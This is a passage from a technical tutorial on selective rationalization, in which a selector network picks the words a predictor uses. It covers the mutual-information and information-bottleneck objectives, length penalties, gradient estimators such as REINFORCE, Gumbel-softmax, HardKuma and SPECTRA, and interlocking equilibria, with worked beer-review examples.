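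Some tasks also have a question or claim for the system to judge against the text. Paranjape and colleagues pass it to the predictor in full. Carton and colleagues do the same in two of their three datasets, where the question or claim is always part of the human rationale. Passing on the full claim would have prevented the failure in Holvoet's experiments, where the selector left it out.

### From mutual information to cross-entropy

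A good rationale should reveal as much as possible about the label. Chang and colleagues write this goal as

maximize I(Y; Z), where Z = m ⊙ X and m is short and connected.

The capital letters stand for quantities that vary across the dataset: X for the text, Y for the label and Z for the rationale. I(Y; Z) is the mutual information between label and rationale, and its definition relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

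H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) ln p(y).

If half of the reviews are positive, H(Y) = ln 2, or about 0.693. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known:

H(Y|Z) = −Σ_z p(z) Σ_y p(y|z) ln p(y|z).

Suppose every rationale makes one of the two labels 90% likely. Then H(Y|Z) = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty,

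I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

which here is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The selector cannot change H(Y), because that depends only on how many texts have each label. Maximizing I(Y; Z) is therefore the same as minimizing H(Y|Z).

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(y|z), so nobody can compute H(Y|Z) directly. The predictor supplies an estimate, f(y|z). For a given rationale z, its average cross-entropy is −Σ_y p(y|z) ln f(y|z). Replacing −ln f with −ln p + ln(p/f), which is the same number, and averaging over all rationales gives

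cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + average of Σ_y p(y|z) ln [p(y|z) / f(y|z)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probabilities to the predictor's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. If the true probability is 0.9 and the predictor gives 0.7, the cross-entropy is 0.441, of which 0.325 comes from the uncertainty in the label and 0.116 from the predictor's error. A perfect predictor would bring the divergence to zero, leaving exactly H(Y|Z). Both networks can train on the same loss because the predictor reduces the divergence and the selector reduces the entropy.

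The substitution is exact only for a perfect predictor. With an imperfect one, the loss can be high because the rationale contains little information or because the predictor has not yet learned to use it, and the selector gets the same training signal in both cases. The selector may therefore reject informative words that the predictor has not yet learned to use, and the two networks can get stuck on a poor choice.

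Random masks add another approximation, because training minimizes the average loss over masks instead of the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose the selector draws "gorgeous amber" and "smells stale" equally often, and the predictor gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, respectively. The averaged prediction is 0.7, for a loss of 0.357, while the average of the two losses is 0.399. Bastings and colleagues show that the average loss can never be lower than the loss of the averaged prediction, so reducing it also limits the loss of a system that averages its predictions over masks.

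Maximizing mutual information alone would not produce short rationales. Z is computed from X and cannot contain more information about the label than X does, so keeping the entire text is always among the best solutions. Mutual information also gives less reward for completing a rationale once the label is clear. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues gave a trained predictor human-marked rationales with some words replaced by random ones from the same review. Once about 60% of the words were original, restoring more of them reduced the loss more slowly. Some later methods replace mutual information for this reason, but most systems keep it and add penalties.

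### Penalties for length and gaps

The full cost in Lei and colleagues' design is the prediction loss plus

Ω(m) = λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

The first sum counts the kept words. The second counts transitions, the places where the mask changes from zero to one or back, so it penalizes scattered words. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Papers also call the first term the L₀ penalty and the second the fused lasso.

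Here are the costs of three selections from the beer review, using invented probabilities and setting λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.04. Only transitions between neighbouring words count, not the start and end of the text.

| Selection | Words kept | Transitions | Probability of correct label | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous amber | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.12 | 0.225 |
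| pour, gorgeous | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.128 | 0.20 | 0.328 |
| whole text | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 | 0.423 |

"Gorgeous amber" is the best selection. "Pour" and "gorgeous" are nearly as informative but form two separate pieces, which adds a penalty of 0.08. The whole text has a lower probability than "gorgeous amber" because this imaginary predictor is imperfect and is wrongly influenced by "smells stale".

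The winner changes with λ₁ once shorter selections are in the running. Suppose "gorgeous" alone gives 0.85 and an empty selection gives 0.5. With λ₂ still at 0.04, the totals are:

| Selection | λ₁ = 0.02 | λ₁ = 0.10 | λ₁ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous amber | **0.225** | 0.385 | 1.185 |
| gorgeous | 0.263 | **0.343** | 0.743 |
| nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 | **0.693** |
| pour, gorgeous | 0.328 | 0.488 | 1.288 |
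| whole text | 0.423 | 1.223 | 5.223 |

When λ₁ rises above about 0.057, the selector drops "amber" because the penalty for keeping it exceeds the reduction in prediction loss. Above about 0.45, it drops "gorgeous" too, and the predictor has to guess without seeing any words. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.08, the selector would keep the whole text, because a mask without gaps has no transitions to penalize. The objective would then be 0.223, compared with 0.265 for "gorgeous amber". Carton and colleagues note that selectors often collapse to keeping everything or nothing.

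Counting only interior transitions also gives words at the edges of a text a small advantage. "Smells stale" is at the end of the review, so it has one transition, while "gorgeous amber" has two.

Suitable weights depend on the scale of the loss, so they do not carry over from one system to another. On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ to twice that. Their loss was a squared error, and the same kind of network reading full reviews had an error of only 0.0087. At λ₁ = 0.0003, keeping 19 words adds a penalty of 0.0057, which is substantial relative to that error but would be small relative to a cross-entropy loss of 0.2.

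### Aiming for a set selection rate

Finding a λ₁ that yields, say, 15% of the words takes trial and error. Chang and colleagues therefore penalize the distance from a chosen rate s:

Ω(m) = λ₁ |(1/n) Σ mₜ − s| + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

Other systems use variants of the first term. Dai and Goebel square the difference between the number of kept tokens and the target number. Jain and colleagues use max(0, share − s), which costs nothing until the share exceeds the limit. For the beer review with a target of two words out of ten, before weighting, the three versions give:

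| Words kept | Distance from the rate | Squared difference in tokens | Only above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 64 | 0.8 |

The squared version needs a much smaller weight, particularly for long texts, where being ten tokens off adds a penalty of 100. The one-sided version lets a selector keep fewer words than the limit when a text has little evidence, but it does not prevent an empty selection.

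*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* describes a system that makes a mask for every possible label. Instead of setting a target rate, it penalizes both the average of each mask and the square of that average, so each additional token adds more to the penalty than the last. The weight on the square is 0.2 for the correct label and 0.05 for the others, because nothing in the training encourages the selector to keep words for a wrong label.

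Bastings and colleagues adjusted the weight λ₁ automatically, raising it while the selector kept more than the target share of words and lowering it when the selector kept less. On the beer reviews, this produced exactly the target rates.

The developer still has to choose s. The share of words that people mark is a natural guide, but it varies even within one collection. Liu and colleagues give averages of 18.5% for beer appearance, 15.6% for beer aroma and 8.9% for hotel cleanliness. These marks are in the test set, so a developer who tunes s to them uses information that would not be available in a new application.

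### The information-bottleneck form

Paranjape and colleagues derive their length control from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while preserving what matters for a task. Its objective is to minimize

β I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z).

The rationale should contain much information about the label and little other information about the text, and β sets the balance between these two goals. The second term becomes the predictor's cross-entropy, as before.

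The first term is harder. By definition, I(X; Z) is the average KL divergence from p(z|x), the distribution of rationales for one text, to p(z), their distribution over all texts. Computing p(z) would require summing over every possible text. Paranjape and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), called a prior:

I(X; Z) ≤ average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The right side exceeds the left by KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)), which cannot be negative, so minimizing the right side puts a ceiling on I(X; Z). Their prior keeps each sentence with a fixed probability π, whatever it says. If θⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence j, the objective becomes

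average prediction loss + β Σⱼ [θⱼ ln(θⱼ/π) + (1 − θⱼ) ln((1 − θⱼ)/(1 − π))].

The derivation also produces a term for the information in the kept sentences themselves. Paranjape and colleagues treat this term as constant and drop it because they assume that the selector's probabilities are unrelated to how unusual the text is. A selector that tends to keep unusual sentences would violate this assumption.

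With π = 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is 0 at θ = 0.2, about 0.22 at θ = 0 and about 1.61 at θ = 1. The penalty is thus 1.39 higher for certainly keeping a sentence than for certainly dropping it, and for any π this difference is ln((1 − π)/π). When every probability is 0 or 1, the bottleneck penalty therefore equals the earlier length penalty with λ₁ = β ln((1 − π)/π), plus a constant. It behaves differently only for probabilities in between, which it pulls towards π from both sides. Paranjape and colleagues set β to 1, so firm choices incur a large penalty during training. In use, their system ranks the sentences by probability and keeps the top share π.

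Under this formula, π has to be below 0.5, because at 0.5 keeping a sentence is penalized no more than dropping it. A mask that keeps every sentence is independent of the text, as the prior requires, but the rationale is then the whole text. When the researchers learned π during training with a one-sided length penalty, it rose to 0.98 or more. With the bottleneck objective and the omitted term restored, it settled at 0.45 on film reviews and 0.14 on a fact-checking dataset.

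They tested their method with BERT on six datasets, averaging over five random starts. On film reviews it scored 84.0 (weighted F1 for the labels), compared with 81.8 for the one-sided penalty, 78.6 for the plain length penalty and 91.0 for a model that read the full text. It also matched its target rates more closely. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions with a target of 20%, it kept 22% of the sentences, while the one-sided penalty kept 4%. But a one-sided penalty is not meant to stop the rate from falling below the target, and the researchers did not test the version that penalizes deviations in both directions. On the beer reviews they tuned their settings on the test set, the only part with human marks, so those scores are probably too optimistic.

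### The 2016 beer-review experiment

In the original experiment, Lei and colleagues used the simple version of the objective, a prediction loss with penalties for length and transitions, and trained on subsets of reviews with less correlated ratings. In the full collection, the average correlation between two aspects was 63.5%, so words about a beer's smell often predicted its appearance rating well. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four, then kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50%.

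They trained a selector and a predictor on each subset and compared the selected words with those from two baselines. One baseline took the words with the highest weights in a network with attention, and the other took the single words and word pairs with the highest weights in a support vector machine. They adjusted the settings so that all methods selected about the same share of words.

| Method | Appearance: precision (selected) | Smell: precision (selected) | Palate: precision (selected) |
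|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Independent selector | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Sequential selector | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

Human annotators marked less than a fifth of the words for appearance and smell, so the selectors were far better than chance at finding the right part of a review. Bastings and colleagues later rebuilt the system and got 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. Their own method, which replaces the yes-or-no draws with a distribution that is easier to train, reached 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%.

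Because the marks cover whole sentences, the figures show less about the choice of individual words. The researchers also selected the training data used for these results to weaken misleading correlations, which a developer with ordinary data may not be able to do. The comparison with attention is also slightly uneven, because an attention weight applies to a vector that already includes information from other words.

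Lei and colleagues also tried the method on finding similar questions in a forum for the Ubuntu operating system. They measured mean average precision, which reflects how high the relevant results rank. Searching with the full body of a question scored 53.0%, while searching with only the 11.6% of words chosen by the sequential selector scored 54.6%. Cutting irrelevant details helped slightly, but the users' own titles did better, at 60.0%.

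These experiments used small recurrent networks, and the same method has worked less well with pretrained models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) compares the two on beer aroma with 20% of the words selected. The BERT version was more accurate, at 82% against 78%, but in the paper's examples it consistently selected meaningless tokens. Liu and colleagues report that on beer appearance, with 10% of the tokens selected, the standard method with BERT had an accuracy of 91.5% but a rationale F1 of only 25.2%. The selector and the predictor can therefore do well on the objective without the selector finding the evidence.

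## Training through a yes-or-no choice

Training adjusts the selector's parameters to improve the objective, but the binary mask makes this difficult. For each token, the selector computes a number v, called the logit, and converts it into a selection probability θ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the token if that number is below θ. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss through these steps, computing how much a slight change at each step would affect the next.

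Suppose θ for "gorgeous" is 0.60 and the random number is 0.35, so the program keeps the word. Raising θ to 0.61 doesn't change the mask, so the loss doesn't change either. The gradient is therefore zero, and training gives the selector no information about whether keeping "gorgeous" was a good choice. Keeping every word with θ above 0.5, without a random draw, has the same problem. The predictor can still train normally because the mask is a fixed input to it.

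The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the selection probabilities:

J = Σ_m p(m | x) C(m),

where C(m) is the prediction loss for mask m plus the penalties for length and gaps. For the ten-word beer review, a program could compute J exactly by running the predictor on all 1,024 masks. With 20 words it would need over a million runs for a single training step on a single text, and typical reviews are much longer. Developers therefore either estimate the gradient of J from a few masks or replace the yes-or-no choice with something smoother.

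### REINFORCE

Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that is also called the score-function estimator. In the formula for J, only the probabilities p(m | x) depend on the selector, so the gradient with respect to its parameters is

∇J = Σ_m C(m) ∇p(m | x).

The derivative of ln p is ∇p/p, so ∇p can be replaced with p ∇ln p:

∇J = Σ_m p(m | x) C(m) ∇ln p(m | x).

This is again an average over masks, so drawing a few masks and averaging C(m) ∇ln p(m | x) gives an estimate that is correct on average. The estimate uses only the value of C(m), so it doesn't require differentiating through the mask.

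When the selector chooses each token independently, the derivative of ln p(m | x) with respect to a token's logit is simply m − θ. Here is the calculation for a single token with θ = 0.6, where the cost is 0.2 if the program keeps the token and 1.0 if it drops it:

| Draw | Probability | Cost | m − θ | Estimate | Estimate with baseline 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.128 |
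| dropped | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.60 | −0.288 |
| average | | 0.52 | 0 | −0.192 | −0.192 |

The average equals the true gradient. The expected loss is 0.2θ + 1.0(1 − θ) = 1 − 0.8θ, which has a slope of −0.8 in θ. Since θ changes with the logit at a rate of θ(1 − θ) = 0.24, the gradient with respect to the logit is −0.8 × 0.24 = −0.192.

Training moves the logit opposite to the gradient, so a negative gradient makes the token more likely to be kept. But when the token is kept, which happens in 60% of draws, the gradient estimate is +0.08, so training lowers the logit when it should raise it. The other 40% of draws raise the logit by a larger amount, which corrects the error only on average.

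Subtracting a baseline from the cost reduces the variance of the estimates. With the average cost of 0.52 as the baseline, the variance falls from 0.111 to 0.006, and both estimates have the right sign. Their mean is still −0.192 because m − θ averages zero. Developers don't know the average cost in advance, so they often use a moving average of recent costs.

The estimates are noisier for long texts because every token's estimate uses the same cost, a single number for the whole mask. Suppose the cost is 0.52 whether "the" is kept or dropped. With θ = 0.6 and no baseline, the estimate for "the" is 0.208 if it is kept and −0.312 if it is dropped. These average to zero, but each draw still moves the logit. A baseline of 0.52 would remove this noise completely if the cost were always 0.52. In a real review, the cost also depends on which other words the program keeps, so some noise remains.

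Each training step therefore draws a few masks, runs the predictor once on each, updates the predictor in the ordinary way, and changes each selector logit according to (C(m) − baseline)(m − θ). Lei and colleagues suggested variance reduction only as a possible improvement. Their selectors chose poor words in the early passes through the data, and precision rose later.

De Cao and colleagues measured how much the noise matters by comparing two methods against a known optimum. For a fixed sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, they found the smallest sufficient set of words by exhaustive search. They then looked for it with REINFORCE, using a moving-average baseline, and with a smooth relaxation similar to HardKuma (described below). REINFORCE found an optimal mask for 9% of sentences, and the relaxation for only 33%. They optimized a separate mask for each sentence, without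 training a selector or predictor, so the difference comes from the optimization method.

Like gradient-free methods such as genetic search, REINFORCE needs only the loss for each mask, so it still works when the program deletes dropped tokens instead of zeroing them.

### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through rounding

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a way to draw random choices that lets gradients through. Applied to a mask, it requires two logits per token, v₁ for keeping it and v₀ for dropping it. The program adds random noise to each and computes

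S = exp((v₁ + G₁)/τ) / [exp((v₁ + G₁)/τ) + exp((v₀ + G₀)/τ)].

Each G is Gumbel noise, computed as −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This noise makes S exceed 0.5 with probability exactly θ, so rounding S to 0 or 1 gives a true draw from the selector's probabilities. The noise does not depend on the selector, so for any given noise, S changes smoothly with the logits.

The temperature τ controls how close S is to 0 or 1. For a token with θ = 0.6, v₁ − v₀ is 0.405. If G₁ − G₀ happens to be 0.552, the results are:

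| Temperature τ | S | Change in S per unit of logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0007 |

At a temperature of 5, the gradient is steady, but S is a poor indicator of whether the program keeps the word. At 0.1, S is nearly a yes-or-no value, but the gradient is almost zero. The gradient would reach 2.5 if the two noisy logits tied, so a low temperature produces many tiny gradients and a few very large ones. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off as low bias with high variance.

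Straight-through rounding gives the predictor the rounded value, M, because with S itself every word would reach the predictor at partial strength. Training then computes the selector's gradient as if M were S. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the basic idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call the result "clearly a biased estimator".

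The bias arises because the correct update depends on the difference in cost between keeping and dropping a word, while the gradient measures the effect of fading the word slightly. Suppose the cost for any mask value m, including fractions, is 0.2 + 0.8(1 − m)². As in the earlier example, the cost is 0.2 for a kept word and 1.0 for a dropped one, so the exact slope in θ is −0.8. But the slope in m is 0 at m = 1 and −1.6 at m = 0, and the simplest straight-through method passes these slopes to θ. With θ = 0.6, the average slope is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1.6) = −0.64. With θ = 0.9 it is only −0.16, so training would do little to make the selector more certain about a useful word. The average is correct at θ = 0.5, in line with *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), which derives a bias for a single yes-or-no variable at every probability except one half. More draws would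 not remove this error, though they do reduce the error of REINFORCE.

In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) used Gumbel noise to make the system of Lei and colleagues converge quickly and stably during training. Carton and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax with BERT to produce only approximately binary masks. Dai and Goebel, who call the technique a standard component of selective rationalization, round the values. They lower the temperature exponentially from 5 to 0.1, reaching about 0.7 halfway through training. Every token gets a usable gradient early on, and S is close to the mask by the end.

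On film reviews, Dai and Goebel's BERT system reached an accuracy of 91.2% with 9.7% of the tokens, compared with 91.4% for the same model on the full text, averaged over ten runs. A much smaller version of BERT lost more accuracy, falling from 87.7% to 86.3%. These results show that the training works well enough for accurate predictions, but not that the selector found the right words, because Dai and Goebel did not compare its choices with words marked by people.

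### HardKuma

Bastings and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They called the distribution HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b, which the selector outputs for each token. The probability of a value of at most k is

F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ.

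To draw a mask value, the program starts with a random number u between 0 and 1 and takes three steps:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a),
t = l + (r − l)k,
m = min(1, max(0, t)).

The first step produces a Kumaraswamy draw. The second stretches it to a slightly wider interval, from l to r, and the third moves everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5 and the interval (−0.1, 1.1), three draws might go as follows:

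| u | k | t | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The probability of an exact 0 is the probability that k is at most 0.1/1.2 = 0.083:

P(0) = F(0.083) = 1 − (1 − 0.289)^0.5 ≈ 0.157.

Similarly, P(1) = 1 − F(0.917) ≈ 0.206. The remaining 64% of draws are fractions.

These fractions make training possible because the clipping step passes no gradient when its result is exactly 0 or 1. The prediction loss can therefore change the selector only through draws that land in between. The gradient estimate is unbiased for an objective that allows fractional masks, not for one that requires strict yes-or-no choices.

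HardKuma also makes the length of the rationale easier to control. The expected share of tokens with a non-zero mask value is

R = (1/n) Σ [1 − Pₜ(0)],

where Pₜ(0) is the probability of an exact 0 for token t. This formula needs no sampling and has ordinary gradients. If all ten words of the beer review had a = b = 0.5, R would be 0.843. The expected number of gaps has a similar formula. For a target rate s, the system solves

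max over λ, min over both networks: average prediction loss + λ(R − s).

The self-adjusting length weight in the previous section uses Lagrangian relaxation. Bastings and colleagues also tried this method with yes-or-no draws and REINFORCE, but training became unstable, and the selector sometimes kept every word.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma improved most clearly on the method of Lei and colleagues for palate, where its precision was 89.8% against 80.2%. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma scored 45.8% with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for a full-text model. It also dropped relatively more words with neutral sentiment. The methods differ in both the distribution they use and how they control length, so better gradients may not explain the whole gain.

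The fractional values weaken the claim that the predictor saw only selected words at full strength and nothing of the rest. After training, the program checks whether 0, 1 or a fraction is the most likely outcome for each token. If it is a fraction, the program uses the mean of the underlying Kumaraswamy distribution, which is 0.53 for a = b = 0.5. Multiplying a word's vector by 0.53 shortens the vector but leaves the word identifiable. Bastings and colleagues rightly count such words as selected when they measure precision. A highlighted passage should also show them as selected, even when their values are low.

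### Choosing the k best words

The methods described so far control the length of a rationale on average. Top-k selection fixes the length exactly by ranking the tokens by score and keeping the k highest. It is simple and deterministic, but a short review with one relevant word gets as many highlights as a review with ten, and the selected words may be scattered.

Ranking blocks gradients just as thresholding does, because a small change in a score has no effect until two words swap places. Gumbel noise can help here too, but *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a single Gumbel-softmax over all the words picks only one of them. To pick k words, the program adds Gumbel noise to every word's score and keeps the k highest results. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026), which uses this technique to decide which parts of a network to keep, describes how to obtain gradients.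 The program applies a softmax to the noisy scores, adjusts the scores to account for the weight already given out, and repeats this k times. Adding the k softmax results gives a soft mask whose values total k. Training can use this mask for gradients, while the predictor receives the k selected words.

*Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) combines the two kinds of gradient to train systems that pick a few items from many candidates, such as documents for a language model to read. The exact gradient has one part that works like REINFORCE and another that comes from ordinary supervised training. Putting an adjustable weight on the noisy REINFORCE part improved the accuracy of the top choice by more than 20% over methods that dropped or approximated that part. This suggests that the noisy part contains useful information, but the experiments did not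 involve rationales.

### SPECTRA

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removed the randomness altogether. Their selector gives each token a score vᵢ, and a small optimization problem inside the network turns the scores into a mask. The program looks for values between 0 and 1 that maximize

Σ vᵢmᵢ + ρ Σ mᵢmᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ mᵢ²,

on the condition that the values add up to no more than a budget B. The first sum favours high-scoring words and the second gives a bonus of ρ for neighbours. Without the last term, the best mask would jump from one set of words to another as the scores changed, and the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. With it, the values can shift gradually.

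For example, suppose the budget for the beer review is two words, and the scores are 0.9 for "gorgeous", 0.7 for "amber", 0.6 for "stale" and much lower for the other words. Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by a temperature of 0.05 to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, ignoring the small bonus for neighbours, the three words get values of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. If the score of "amber" rises by 0.02, the last two values become 0.8 and 0.2, so the selector gets an exact gradient without sampling. After training, the temperature is 0.001 and the values are 1, 1 and 0.

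During training, the budget therefore limits the total of the values, so three words can share a budget of two. When the classifier is in use, the budget limits the number of words. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), a later system that picks out words to rewrite so that a text's label changes, uses SPECTRA partly because this limit is easy to set. SPECTRA finds the best mask by going through the text word by word and tracking how much of the budget it has used. The time needed grows with the length of the text multiplied by the budget. On long film reviews, one pass through the training data took 600 seconds, compared with 120 each for REINFORCE and HardKuma. On single sentences, it took 20 seconds, compared with 10 for REINFORCE and 18 for HardKuma.

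### A comparison over five runs

Guerreiro and Martins also compared these methods, using similar small recurrent networks and five random starts. The table gives the mean, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. Label F1 measures the predictions, and the other two columns measure agreement with human marks. Sparsemax is a form of attention that gives many words a weight of exactly zero.

| Method | Hotels: label F1 | Hotels: rationale F1 | Beer: rationale F1 |
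|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.14 (0.13–0.18) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| Sparsemax | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

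The spread between runs is as informative as the averages. On beer, one HardKuma run produced the best rationales in the table, while another produced rationales with no overlap with the human marks. Some HardKuma runs ended with empty rationales. SPECTRA never matched HardKuma's best run, but its worst run was still usable. The moving-average baseline did not improve REINFORCE on these measures, although it helped in the one-token example.

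The comparison is not entirely even. The first three methods tended to keep everything or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins forced those methods' selections to a fixed length after training. The table shows the results with top-k, which suits the human marks badly because those cover whole sentences. When the program instead picked one unbroken chunk, Gumbel-softmax scored 0.42 on beer and plain REINFORCE scored 0.35. The researchers also tuned HardKuma carefully, and it did poorly when they forced its selections to a fixed length in the same way. The networks were also small and dated from 2021. Dai and Goebel's later results with BERT suggest that Gumbel-softmax can be much more reliable than it looks here, at least for predicting labels.

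### Picking a method and fixing the mask

For a new system built on a pretrained model, straight-through Gumbel-softmax with a falling temperature is a sensible first choice. It needs only one run of the predictor per text in each step, and the predictor never receives a fractional mask. SPECTRA is better if no rationale may exceed a set length, or if the developer can tolerate slower training but not many failed runs. HardKuma works well when the target is an average length, as long as someone checks how many mask values remain fractional. REINFORCE is mainly useful when the predictor's input cannot change gradually, as when tokens are deleted, and it should have a baseline and several masks per text.

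| Method | Mask in training | Gradient | Control of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | binary | unbiased, noisy | penalty |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | binary | biased, less noisy | penalty |
| HardKuma | partly fractional | unbiased for fractional masks | average rate |
| SPECTRA | partly fractional | exact for fractional masks | upper limit per text |

The random methods can also all behave differently after training. During training, the predictor sees a new random mask each time, but users expect the same text to produce the same highlights. Most systems therefore switch to a fixed rule, such as keeping every word with θ above 0.5. If the selector gives all ten words of the beer review a probability of 0.2, training masks keep two words on average, while the fixed mask keeps none. If every probability is 0.6, training masks keep six words on average, while the fixed mask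 keeps all ten.

Switching to top-k corrects the length but not the mismatch with training. With ten probabilities of 0.2, any given pair of words appears alone in fewer than 1% of training masks, so the predictor was rarely trained on the pair that top-k picks. The mismatch disappears only as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

A developer can measure accuracy and selection rate on the validation texts twice, once with random masks and once with the fixed rule. A large difference means that the training results do not show how the system will perform in use. The developer should also use the fixed rule when choosing which saved version of the model to keep, and should consider selection rate as well as accuracy. Guerreiro and Martins found that early stopping based on prediction scores often favoured versions of HardKuma that selected almost the whole text. With HardKuma, the developer should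 also round the remaining fractions in the mask to 0 or 1 and measure accuracy again. A sharp drop means that the predictor was relying on partly selected words.

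## When the two networks settle on the wrong words

Even an exact gradient only shows which words would help the predictor as it currently is. If the predictor has adapted to poorly chosen words, the selector gets no signal to switch to better ones, so the predictor never learns to use them. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this interlocking. Many papers don't distinguish it from degeneration, in which the choice of words signals the label although the words themselves are not evidence for it.

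### Two sentences, two stable outcomes

Suppose the task is to judge a beer's smell from a two-sentence review: "It pours a gorgeous amber. It smells stale." The smell sentence is the better evidence, but the looks sentence helps a little, because a beer's ratings tend to rise and fall together. Suppose also that the selector happened to start with looks sentences and the predictor has adapted to them. These are the payoffs from the paper's two-sentence example, written as losses that both networks share:

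| | Predictor adapted to smell sentences | Predictor adapted to looks sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the smell sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps the looks sentence | 20 | 2 |

Training is now at a loss of 2. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has not learned to use smell sentences. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both switch, but training adjusts each network to the other's current behavior. In game theory, a state in which neither side gains by changing alone is a Nash equilibrium. The table has two, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

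### Why training can get stuck at the extremes

Let π be the probability that the selector keeps the smell sentence. For a predictor f, let A(f) be its average loss on smell sentences and B(f) its average loss on looks sentences. The expected loss is

L(π, f) = π A(f) + (1 − π) B(f).

For a fixed predictor, this is a straight line in π. Now give each π the predictor that suits it best:

L\*(π) = min over f of L(π, f).

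The paper proves that L\* is concave, which means that its curve never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. To see why, take two selectors with probabilities π₁ and π₂, and mix them in the proportions β and 1 − β. Let f̂ be the best predictor for the mixture. Then

L\*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) = β L(π₁, f̂) + (1 − β) L(π₂, f̂) ≥ β L\*(π₁) + (1 − β) L\*(π₂).

The equality holds because the loss is linear in π. The inequality holds because the same f̂ is used with both selectors, so it cannot do better on either one than a predictor trained for that selector alone.

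A concave curve reaches its lowest value at one end of the interval, but the other end can be a local minimum. With only the two predictors in the table, the lines are 20 − 19π and 2 + 8π. The lower of the two lines is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. A selector that starts at π = 0.5 keeps the right sentence half the time, but following the slope downhill takes it to π = 0.

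The proof also covers longer texts if π stands for the probabilities of whole masks. It doesn't directly cover a selector that draws each token independently, because the loss is not linear in the separate token probabilities.

Concavity allows traps but doesn't guarantee them, since a straight line is also concave. If a single predictor could reach a loss of 1 on smell sentences and 2 on looks sentences, L\* would be 2 − π, which decreases steadily toward the right answer. But a real predictor trained only on looks sentences might have a loss of 10 on smell sentences, and the selector's gradient depends on that predictor, not the ideal one. So a trap can come from what the predictor has trained on as well as from the shape of L\*.

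### Testing for interlocking with first sentences

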